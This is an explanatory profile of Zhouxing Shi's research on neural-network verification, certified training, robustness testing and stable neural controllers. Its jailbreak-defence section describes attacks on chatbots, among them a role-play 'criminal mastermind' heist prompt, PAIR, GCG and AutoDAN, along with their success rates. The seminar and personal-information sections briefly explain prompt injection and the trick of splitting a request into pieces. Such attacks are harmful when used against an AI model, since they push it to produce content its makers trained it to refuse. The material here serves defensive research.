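# Zhouxing Shi: career and research from Tsinghua University to UC Riverside

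## Education, appointments and stated aims

Zhouxing Shi is a computer scientist who works on making AI models more reliable and on proving mathematically how neural networks behave. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2020 and his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2025 under Cho-Jui Hsieh. He has been an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, since July 2025. He has worked on models ranging from image classifiers and chatbots to small networks that control physical systems. He was also on the team whose software, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the annual contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks every year from 2021 to 2024.

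### Robustness, testing and proof

A neural network can score well on its test examples and still go wrong on an input that looks nearly identical to one of them. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change, which can happen in two ways. An attacker can take a photograph that the network labels correctly and adjust the pixels, too slightly for a person to care, until the network mislabels it. The adjusted photograph is called an adversarial example. Inputs can also change without an attacker when they come from a different source than the training data, as when a network trained on photographs has to recognise sketches of the same objects. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested image classifiers for this second kind of robustness, using sketches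 among other things.

Researchers usually measure either kind of robustness by collecting images from the new source, or running a program that searches for adversarial examples, and counting the errors. The resulting percentage is accurate for the inputs they tried but doesn't cover the others, which are too numerous to test. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 3^784 variants, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros, even if each pixel can only stay as it is or become one step lighter or darker.

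Verification is the attempt to cover all of them at once. Hsieh (2025), in *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, defines it in one line, as proving that a network's output meets a constraint throughout a region of inputs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, give the version for robustness. Start from an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and let S be the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of it:

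S = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }

The network gives every class a score, and f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival class. The problem is to find the minimum of f over S. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, the correct class scores highest everywhere in S, and no alteration of size ε or less can change the network's answer.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for simple networks, so nobody has a method that does it quickly in every case. Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, therefore often compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 is enough for a proof. A lower bound of −0.2 is also correct but is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be on either side of zero. Showing that the network is at fault requires finding an input in S on which it errs.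 A verification attempt can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion, and much of the research in this field aims to make inconclusive results less common.

A proof also needs a set S that can be defined mathematically, such as all images whose pixel values are within ε of a given photograph's. No formula defines every sketch of a dog, so researchers study changes of source, like the change from photographs to sketches, by collecting examples and counting errors. Shi works on both proofs and this kind of testing.

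### Tsinghua and the link to UCLA

Shi has a B.Eng. from Tsinghua's department of computer science and technology. The two earliest papers listed on his website are about language, and he wrote both with Minlie Huang of the same department. One, from the 2019 AAAI conference, is on discourse parsing in multi-party dialogues, which means working out how the remarks in a group conversation relate to one another. The other, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2020, is on the robustness of programs that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, specifically when someone modifies the sentences with words that both share.

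He was working with Hsieh's group before he graduated. Shi and Huang, at Tsinghua, wrote *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (ICLR 2020) with Hsieh, Huan Zhang and Kai-Wei Chang, at UCLA. Shi and colleagues credit the Tsinghua Scholarship for Undergraduate Overseas Studies in the acknowledgements. Shi probably spent part of his degree at UCLA on this scholarship, although the acknowledgement doesn't mention a place or date.

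A second joint paper, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), followed within the year. It introduced auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes guaranteed bounds for neural networks in general. Shi shares first authorship with Kaidi Xu and Huan Zhang. His address on the paper is still Tsinghua, as is that of Yihan Wang, who later wrote five more papers with him. By the end of the year in which he took his first degree, Shi had the adviser, the main collaborators and the software that much of his doctorate would rely on.

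### The doctorate

Shi completed his doctorate in UCLA's computer science department in 2025, with a dissertation called "Trustworthy AI with Verifiable Guarantees and Empirical Robustness", a title that covers both proofs and tests. Two years earlier, in a short talk at the UCLA Science Hub called *Evaluation, Verification, and Training for Robust Machine Learning*, Shi (2023) had divided his work into the three areas the title lists. Evaluation meant testing models on data from new sources. Under verification he described increasingly general methods: first one for transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), then one for any network that can be written as a graph of operations, then one for graphs of higher order, with "real-world verification problems" as the goal. Training meant certified training, in which the developer trains a network for a good guaranteed worst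 case as well as good measured accuracy.

The talk ends with thanks to Amazon, which paid for part of this period. Besides the four contest wins, Shi's homepage lists an Amazon fellowship through the Science Hub for 2022–2023, a UCLA Dissertation Year Award for 2024–2025, and an award from NVIDIA's academic grant programme in 2025. He gives no month or project for the NVIDIA award, so it could date from the end of his time at UCLA or the start of his time at Riverside.

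He also worked at Google. On the first page of the 2023 paper on effective robustness, Shi and Alex Beutel, whose address by then was OpenAI, share the footnote "Work done while at Google". Hsieh has both Google and UCLA addresses there. The footnote has no dates or job titles, but Shi was a doctoral student, so he was most likely an intern. He probably started before the end of February 2023, because he cited the paper as a preprint in his Science Hub talk on the 23rd. His homepage doesn't list past jobs, so he may have had other internships.

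### Riverside and the seminar

Shi was one of 73 permanent faculty who joined UC Riverside for the 2025–26 academic year, according to UCR News' *UCR welcomes new faculty members* (2025). He is in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. Jay Lim, who joined the department the same year, works on program verification, which involves proving properties of ordinary software.

In his first term Shi taught a seminar called "Robust and Verifiable AI", and its schedule is a fair guide to what he thinks newcomers should learn and in what order. According to Shi's *Seminar in CS*, the course opened on 29 September with an introduction, followed by lectures on adversarial examples, data from new sources, and basic verification methods. Each student then led a discussion of two or three papers. The discussions began with attacks and defences for machine learning in general, then moved on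 to language software, including code generators and detectors of AI-written text. They covered verification in late October and early November, then the security of large language models for several weeks. The last discussions, just before the final projects, were on formal methods for those models.

Of the 24 student-led slots, 14 are about language software or language models. Eight of those cover jailbreaking, prompt injection and the defences against them. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its makers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read while doing a job for someone else. Six slots are about verification, including two of the 14 on language. Shi's own lecture and an optional colloquium also cover verification.

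Half of the grade came from a research project, for which teams of up to three students submitted code and a report of at most four pages. Paper presentations counted for 30% and participation in discussion for 20%. When grading the final reports, Shi gave more weight to completeness and correctness (30% each) than to the significance of the contribution (20%), which seems sensible because students had about six weeks to finish the project after proposing it.

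### What he says he is after

Shi explains in the course description why he uses proofs. He writes that the course will go beyond making models robust against "known manipulations" to making them verifiable, in order to build trust and "prevent unknown failures".

A developer can train a network to withstand every published attack and test it against all of them, but somebody may publish an attack next year that gets through. A proof over a set S also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside S. The word "unknown" is still a bit generous, because somebody has to choose the set and the condition beforehand, and the proof doesn't cover failures outside either of them. For example, an image classifier with a proof for small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

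The limitation is more severe for language models. In 2020 Shi and his co-authors left BERT, a large pre-trained language model of the time, out of their transformer experiments because it was too hard to verify tightly, and today's models are far larger. S is also hard to define, because the many ways of phrasing one harmful request don't form a neat ball around a sentence. Consistent with this, the seminar's language slots are overwhelmingly about attacks and defences, which deal with known manipulations. One of the two slots on verifying language models is on formal mathematical reasoning, where a model typically writes a proof and a separate program checks it. The resulting guarantee covers that particular output but not the model's behaviour in general.

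Shi gave two talks at Riverside that October, both about verifiable guarantees for AI. The first, on 17 October, was also the seminar's optional colloquium. Its abstract, in UC Riverside's *Trustworthy AI with Verifiable Guarantees* (2025), begins with general-purpose frameworks for verifying networks of many designs. It then covers what Shi calls verification-aware training, which produces networks that are easier to prove things about, and ends with an application to network-based controllers for physical systems, with a proof that the controlled system is stable. The abstract of the second talk, given on 31 October, is in UC Riverside's *Formal verification and verification-aware training for trustworthy AI* and is nearly the same. Its main addition is work on testing whether verifiers are sound, meaning that they never report a false statement as proved. A bug in a verifier can produce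 a false guarantee without anybody noticing.

Neither abstract mentions language models, although the seminar covers them at length. On his homepage, Shi describes his focus as "developing more trustworthy and reliable AI models" and lists current interests that include the alignment of language models (getting them to behave as their developers and users intend), the interplay of generative AI with verifiers and formal methods, and verifiable models for "mission-critical applications". Perhaps the talks cover work that already has results, while the homepage describes work he would like to expand.

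His homepage, course page and talk abstracts contain no statement on AI policy or the larger risks that some researchers expect from advanced AI. The word "safety" appears often, but in the narrower sense of a property that a verifier can check or a language model's resistance to misuse.

### The group in 2026

As of January 2026, Shi was looking for doctoral students to start that autumn. His publication list from April has one paper from a 2026 conference, on certified training for stable controllers, with Shi as first author and Hsieh and Huan Zhang still among the co-authors. The three preprints listed above it are with other collaborators. One is a benchmark for whether models that handle both images and text reveal personal information. Another, with Guy Katz and others, is on verifying networks that can stop computing early when an input is easy. The third is on synthetic data for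 aligning language models.

Shi is the last author on the benchmark paper and on a 2025 paper about testing verifiers for soundness. In computer science, the last author is usually the senior member of the team. As a student, he was first or joint first author on most of his papers.

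## Experiments on language and vision models

Shi's first paper with Minlie Huang, *A Deep Sequential Model for Discourse Parsing on Multi-Party Dialogues* (2018), presents a discourse parsing program that links each remark in a group chat to the earlier one it responds to. On chats between players of an online game, the program scored 73.2% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links, against 69.6% for the best competing method. *Molweni* (2020), a later dataset paper, called the program the state of the art on those chats.

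### Paraphrases with swapped words

The second paper with Huang, *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (2019), is closer to Shi's later work because it is about finding inputs that break a model. Shi and Huang tested what happens to models that recognise paraphrases when the words shared by both sentences change. A site like Quora could use such models to match duplicate questions.

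One pair of Quora questions was "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" BERT correctly classified them as paraphrases, with 99.4% confidence. Shi and Huang's program then replaced "purpose" with "measure" and "life" with "value" in both questions. The new questions are a bit odd, but they match each other about as well as the originals did. BERT classified them as different, with 85.2% confidence.

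For pairs that aren't paraphrases, the program starts with two unrelated questions and puts the same new words into both. For example, a question about recovering a Gmail account and one about school management software can both be changed to mention a credit score, which makes them look more alike though they still ask different things. For both kinds of pair, a separate BERT model that fills in blanks suggests words that fit both sentences. The program keeps the words that most lower the tested model's score for the right answer, and continues until that model gets the pair wrong or the program runs out of steps.

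BERT's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 24.1% on 1,000 Quora pairs and from 97.0% to 23.8% on sentence pairs from news articles. The program looked for word swaps that would make BERT fail, and such swaps were easy to find for most pairs. The results therefore don't measure how often BERT fails on pairs with swapped words in general.

Swapping words can also make a pair's original label wrong. To check, Shi and Huang asked crowd workers to label 100 altered Quora pairs that BERT had got wrong. The workers' majority answer matched the intended label for 79% of them, compared with 92% for unaltered pairs, so BERT was probably right about some of the pairs counted as errors. But even if it was right about every pair on which the workers disagreed with the label, its accuracy on altered pairs would be only about 40%.

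Shi and Huang then trained the models further, with altered pairs making up about a tenth of the examples. BERT's accuracy on altered pairs rose to 66.0% for Quora and 87.0% for the news articles, and fell by only a point on unaltered Quora pairs. BiMPM, an older model, improved much less on the altered Quora pairs, from 11.1% to 21.4%. The same method produced the training and test pairs, so the gains are specific to this kind of alteration. By the time the paper came out at a conference in 2020, Shi had already moved from testing to proof in his work on verifying transformers.

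### Effective robustness

Shi's study from his time at Google examines how models handle data from a new source, rather than data that has been deliberately altered. A model that recognises sketches better than another may just be better at recognising objects in general. Effective robustness accounts for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on data from the new source exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

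Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The familiar data was ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If you plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points lie close to a straight line, provided that you first convert each accuracy p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy for each model, and

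effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

Suppose models with 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually get 45% on sketches. A model that gets 70% on photographs and 50% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Among the more accurate models in the 2020 study, most of those well above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. Other researchers later reported large gains for CLIP-type models, which learn from web images and their captions. But they still used ImageNet as the familiar data, even though these models hadn't trained on it. A model tends to score lower on images from a source it wasn't trained on, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model can beat without being unusually robust.

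Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of familiar test set matters by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test set, but the ImageNet models mostly did when held-out YFCC images were used instead. The models and their answers on the shifted photographs were the same in both comparisons.

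Their solution was to use both test sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction comes from a plane instead of a line:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

They chose w₁, w₂ and b to fit more than 100 models as closely as possible, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Then they did the same for ImageNet and LAION, another web collection. These are the average effective robustness values, in percentage points, over four shifted test sets:

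| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only familiar test set | Both familiar test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The LAION models' lead of 11 points disappears, and the YFCC models' lead shrinks from about 4 points to less than 1.

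An extra variable can't worsen the fit on the models used for fitting, so the better evidence comes from downloaded models that Shi and colleagues left out of it. The average for downloaded LAION models fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. Some others kept part of their lead, including models made by blending a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which went from 8.29 to 4.68 in the LAION comparison. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the blended models, because it isn't clear what counts as a blend's training data.

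Web-trained models can still be much better at recognising sketches, and anyone who only wants to classify sketches should probably use one. But the study undermines the idea that learning from captions makes a model robust in a way that its training data doesn't account for. The method requires knowing what that data was, so it doesn't work for models whose developers keep it private.

### A defence against jailbreaking

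In 2024 Shi returned to deliberate attacks, this time on chatbots. He and Yihan Wang are joint first authors of a defence against jailbreaking that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, tested on three models. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a role-playing story, for example, and reword it endlessly. The attacker has less control over the chatbot's answer, which often makes it obvious what the request was. The defence works backwards from that answer:

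1. The chatbot writes an answer. If this is a refusal, the user gets a refusal and the process ends.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful one if there are several possibilities.
3. The program calculates how likely the chatbot would be to give that answer to the guessed request. If this is very unlikely, the guess is probably bad, and the user gets the original answer.
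4. If the guess passes, the chatbot responds to it. If the chatbot refuses, the user gets a refusal. If it doesn't, the user gets the original answer unchanged.

In one test, the attacker told GPT-3.5 that it was a criminal mastermind planning a heist, and GPT-3.5 produced a plan. The second model reduced the plan to the request "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused.

Wang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests. One of their attacks was PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request to get past the chatbot. The table gives the share of requests for which PAIR failed.

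| Chatbot | No defence | Defence added after the attack | Attack aimed at the defended chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |

The last column is the most informative, because a real attacker would adapt. The defence did much better there than the other three, none of which exceeded 6% on Vicuna. With only 50 requests, though, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The scoring was also generous, because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer's harmfulness 10 out of 10. Some of the answers that count as defended could still be fairly harmful.

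Two other attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, use the model's internal calculations. The defence stopped 96% to 100% of these attacks, but Wang and colleagues had aimed them only at undefended models, so the figures don't measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who used the same techniques and knew about it.

The defence roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time on ordinary prompts, from 42 to 87 seconds. Cutting off the second response after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds. GPT-4's average rating of Vicuna's answers fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, while its ratings of the other two chatbots fell by only about 0.1. The defence can lower quality by refusing harmless requests when the second model infers the wrong prompt.

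All three chatbots are several generations old, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues describe more lasting limitations: the defence doesn't help if the chatbot would answer the plain request anyway, and it may miss harmful answers written in a cipher.

Shi, Wang and Fan Yin share first authorship of another 2024 paper, on how well detectors of AI-written text withstand attempts to fool them.

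### Personal information in photographs

*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026), on which Shi is the last of four authors, also centres on refusals. The researchers tested whether models that handle both images and text protect well-known and unknown people equally. They showed 200 faces to 18 open-source models and asked for 20 kinds of personal information about each, from eye colour to social security number. Fifty of the faces belonged to famous people, 50 to people with some online presence and 50 to people with almost none. A program had generated the other 50.

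On average, the models refused 60.6% of the questions about famous people and 69.0% of those about the least-known real people. When they did answer, a classifier flagged personal information in 9.10% of the answers about famous people and 5.34% of those about the least-known. Shahariar and colleagues suspect that the models memorised facts about famous people during training. That is plausible, but the photographs of the two groups came from different collections, which could explain part of the gap. The differences between models were much larger. LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 26.36% on the disclosure measure, and Phi-3.5 averaged 0.10%.

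A flagged answer isn't necessarily true. Shahariar and colleagues checked 400 responses about names and dates of birth by hand, 100 for each group. Seven were correct for the famous people, two for those with some online presence, and none for the rest. In one example, a model invented a specific street address for a generated face, which is bad behaviour but doesn't leak anybody's data.

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean disclosure either. When the researchers split the request into pieces, a common jailbreaking trick, Qwen3 8B refused only 11.7% of the time, but the classifier flagged 2.3% of its other answers. The benchmark results don't cover commercial models, which may behave differently.

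### Training data for chat models

Shi's other recent experiments are about post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small set of difficult examples could replace a much larger set of easy ones. Shi is the fifth of seven authors, and the first, Shangjian Yin, lists affiliations with both UC Riverside and Microsoft.

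Yin and colleagues built the PiKa dataset by having GPT-4o write specialised questions from the point of view of thousands of invented people, such as experts in medicine or law. A language model wrote several answers to each question, and they kept the one a separate scoring model rated highest. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on 30,000 of these examples and compared it with Meta's chat version, which was trained on over 10 million. On a standard set of chat questions, a judge model rated the PiKa version's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's 32.82% of the time, after a correction for length, compared with 28.36% for Meta's version. When the judge compared the two Llama versions directly, the PiKa version won 52.42% of the time, close to a tie.

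Difficulty seems to matter. With 10,000 examples each, the hardest set produced a win rate of 31.01% and the easiest 21.86%. Other factors must matter too, because a set made without the invented people was slightly harder than the easiest one but produced a win rate of only 13.84%. GPT-4o, the main judge, may favour answers in the style of the training data it helped to create. PiKa stayed ahead of Meta's version when GPT-5 was the judge, but GPT-5 is from the same company as GPT-4o.

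The advantage didn't extend to tests with fixed answers. The PiKa version solved 52.84% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 71.72% for Meta's. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of maths in their data.

*GRLO* (2026), another paper Shi co-wrote, tests whether training a model on open-ended conversation also improves its maths and coding. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones, with rewards here based on human preferences. With 5,000 prompts and 22.7 hours of GPU time, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on tests including maths and code rose from 24.1 to 63.1. A strong competing method that trained directly on problems with checkable answers needed about 46 times as much data and 68 times as much computing. Adding that kind of training after GRLO mainly helped with harder competition maths.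 The starting model had no post-training, so part of the 39-point gain may come from learning to present answers properly rather than from getting better at the problems.

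## Proofs about neural networks

Nearly all of Shi's papers on proofs use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's output by passing limits through the network layer by layer. Loose limits are quick to compute but often too wide to prove anything.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and one output:

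y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The task is to prove that y stays below 1.5. It does, because y is x with any minus sign removed, so it never exceeds 1. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of neurons that way, so verifiers need a more mechanical method.

The crudest method is interval bound propagation, which bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. That bound is correct but doesn't prove that y is below 1.5, because the calculation allows both terms to be 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

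Linear limits avoid this problem by keeping x in the formula. If z can be anything from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When you add these, x cancels out:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

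So y is below 1.5. Lower limits are also straight lines, but their slope can vary, because ReLU(z) is at least λz for any λ from 0 to 1. Using the same slope for both terms gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum, whereas slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of individual neurons to tighten the bound.

For a larger network, the program starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its line, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. The result is a formula of the form a·x + c. If each input can move by up to ε from its starting value in x₀, the lowest possible value of the formula is

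a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|) + c

The difference between intervals and linear limits grows quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for some inner layers so they could divide the work between two graphics processors. This shifted the output limits by up to 5.64 for a four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer one.

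Intervals can also prove the claim about y if you split the problem at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. The same argument works between −1 and 0, and the two halves cover every possible input. This method, called branch-and-bound, splits the problem, computes limits for each part, and keeps splitting the parts that are still inconclusive. The number of parts can become unmanageable, since splitting every part in two 30 times produces more than a billion. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines linear limits with branch-and-bound, so it needs less splitting.

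### Transformers

When Shi began this work, verifiers could handle fairly simple networks but not transformers. The obstacle was the attention layer, which updates the representation of each word by mixing in information from the others. It calculates how much of each word to mix in by multiplying numbers derived from one word by numbers derived from another, then dividing so that the shares add up to 1. If an attacker changes the input, both numbers in a product can change at once. The line used for ReLU doesn't work for these products because it has only one variable.

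Shi and colleagues used planes instead of lines in their 2020 paper. Suppose p is at least a and q is at least b. Then (p − a)(q − b) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ bp + aq − ab

The right-hand side is linear, so the program can pass it on like any other bound. A similar argument gives the upper bound. For division, they first bounded 1/q and then treated the quotient as another product.

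Attention also makes every position in a sentence depend on every other, so working backwards from the output means tracking every pair of words. Shi and colleagues avoided this by working forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On scaled-down models, this took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for working backwards throughout, and the guarantees were almost identical.

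They tested the method on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the guarantee is a distance that one word's numbers can move without changing the answer. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that does change it, since no correct guarantee can exceed that distance. These are the averages for ten Yelp reviews:

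| Layers | Guarantee from intervals | Guarantee from linear limits | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear limits are far better than intervals, but the guarantee falls from 48% of the possible maximum to 7% with only two more layers. On a set of film reviews it fell less, from 69% to 29%. Shi and colleagues also removed part of a step called layer normalisation from the transformers to get tighter limits. Another weakness is that the guarantee covers small changes to the numbers that represent a word, whereas an attacker replaces the word itself, and a distance of 0.07 may be too short to reach any other word.

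### auto_LiRPA and certified training

The transformer paper required new mathematics and code for one type of network, as earlier work had for other types. Xu and colleagues wanted to end this repeated work, which they compared to the time when researchers had to derive the gradients for training each network by hand. Their library, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a graph of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, and has a rule for bounding each one. It works backwards through the graph from the output. Where several later operations use the same value, it adds up their contributions before going further back. Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting bounds are correct for any graph without loops if each operation's rule is correct.

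The library can also handle swaps of actual words. In one experiment, an attacker could replace up to six words of a film review with synonyms from a fixed list. An ordinary transformer classified 82.0% of the reviews correctly, but Xu and colleagues could prove only 38.7% safe from every allowed combination of swaps. They could prove almost none safe for an LSTM, an older kind of language network.

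They got much better results with certified training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Certified training instead reduces a guaranteed upper limit on the loss over all the allowed changes to each example. The usual training methods still apply because this limit changes smoothly enough with the weights. The transformer's accuracy fell to 78.5%, but the share of reviews with a proof rose to 77.4%.

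For images, the difficulty was the number of classes. Earlier training with linear limits compared the correct class with every other class separately, so each added class required more computation. Xu and colleagues treated the loss itself as the network's output, so they had only one number to bound. This let them use linear limits on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with training that took about three to five times as long as ordinary training. Without this change, the program ran out of memory.

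The results were modest. Their best Tiny ImageNet model classified 27.8% of the test images correctly, and they could prove 15.9% safe from changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value, a single step on the usual scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed changes of up to 8/255. The model classified 46.3% of the images correctly, and they could prove 33.4% safe. Ordinary networks score well over 90% on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy. Linear limits also had less of an advantage over intervals than in the earlier transformer work. Training the same Tiny ImageNet network with intervals gave proofs for 14.9% of the images, only one percentage point less. Certified training seems to produce networks for which even crude limits work fairly well.

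Certified training with intervals could require a warm-up period of hundreds or even thousands of passes through the data. Shi and his co-authors shortened it in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) with better starting weights, a normalisation step in every layer and an extra penalty for loose limits. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), they applied linear limits to a network's derivatives to guarantee a maximum for how fast its output can change near a given input.

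### Deciding where to split

Branch-and-bound is especially convenient for ReLU because splitting a ReLU neuron's input range at zero leaves a straight line on each side, which needs no approximation. Many networks use curved functions, such as sigmoid or sine, for which splitting at zero may not help much. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these functions and to operations with several inputs, such as multiplication. The extended method, called GenBaB, appeared at the TACAS conference in 2025.

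GenBaB has to choose both a neuron and a point in that neuron's range. For a range from l to u, it picks the point p that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines:

area(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dz

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the lines to the left and right of p. The program calculates the best points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model.

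GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final limit. Computing the new limit in full for every neuron would take too long, so GenBaB reuses the linear limits from its first attempt at a proof. These already express each neuron in terms of the input, which lets it skip all the layers in between.

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images after removing those that a basic method could already prove and those for which an attack succeeded. For a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, alpha-beta-CROWN without splitting proved 4 of 100 cases, and GenBaB proved 60. Most of the improvement came from the new way of choosing neurons, which raised the number proved from 9 with basic splitting to 56. The precomputed points added the last 4. GenBaB was less effective on larger networks, proving only 22 cases with 500 neurons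 per layer.

It also raised the number of proofs for a small vision transformer from 11 to 65 out of a possible 72. But splitting only the ReLU neurons gave 63, so most of the improvement didn't come from the more general method. The sine results are better evidence for that method, since those networks have no ReLUs.

Another test used a network that plans the output of power stations. The conditions were physical, such as whether the plan balances supply and demand closely enough. An attack found a counterexample in one of 23 cases, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

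### Controllers with a proof of stability

Stability is another property that goes beyond small changes to an image. A drone's controller, for instance, should return the drone to a steady hover after a disturbance. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number that works like energy and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes this number fall by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the system must settle at the target.

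The proof usually covers only a certain region of starting states. Earlier researchers required the energy to fall throughout a chosen box, then looked for the largest region inside the box bounded by a single energy level. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the condition. Shi was the third author of this paper, which appeared at the ICML conference. For a Lyapunov function V and a cut-off ρ, they required every state in the box to meet at least one of these conditions:

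- V falls by the required percentage, and the next state is still in the box.
- V is already at or above ρ, so the state is outside the region that the proof covers.

The verifier no longer has to prove anything about the energy of states the guarantee doesn't cover. The region can also extend to the sides of the box. In their simple two-dimensional example, the old approach certifies a circle with an area of about 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square around it, with an area of 4.

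Shi and his coauthors trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, repeatedly searching for states that violated the Lyapunov condition and correcting the networks on them. They ran the full verifier only at the end. This produced the first stability proofs for neural controllers that rely on sensor readings instead of knowing the exact state. One such controller steered a simulated drone in two dimensions using six distance readings, and its proof took 8.9 hours.

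Correcting a network on individual states doesn't make its guaranteed limits tight, which is one reason the final proof can be slow. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on the limits themselves. Their method, CT-BaB, appeared at the L4DC conference in 2026. Existing certified training dealt with a small neighbourhood around each example, but they needed a guarantee for the whole box. Because limits for such a large set are very loose, they divided the box into pieces and, during training, split in two any piece that still failed. For the drone with a known state, the number of pieces grew from about 46,000 to 29 million.

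The next table gives the size of the region proved stable, including results for a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues. The sizes are volumes in the space of possible states, so they can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the CT-BaB region as a share of the box.

| System | Variables in the state | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
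| Pendulum | 2 | 53.28 | 239.04 | 505.4 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 14.38 | 18.27 | 20.79 | 58% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | – | 1.35 | 8% |
| Drone, state known | 6 | – | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1% |
| Drone, sensor readings only | 8 | – | 0.0000000067 | 0.0000011 | 0.1% |

For the drone with sensors, CT-BaB's region is 164 times as large as the earlier one, but it fills only about a thousandth of the box. The fraction is small partly because the box has eight dimensions. Even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

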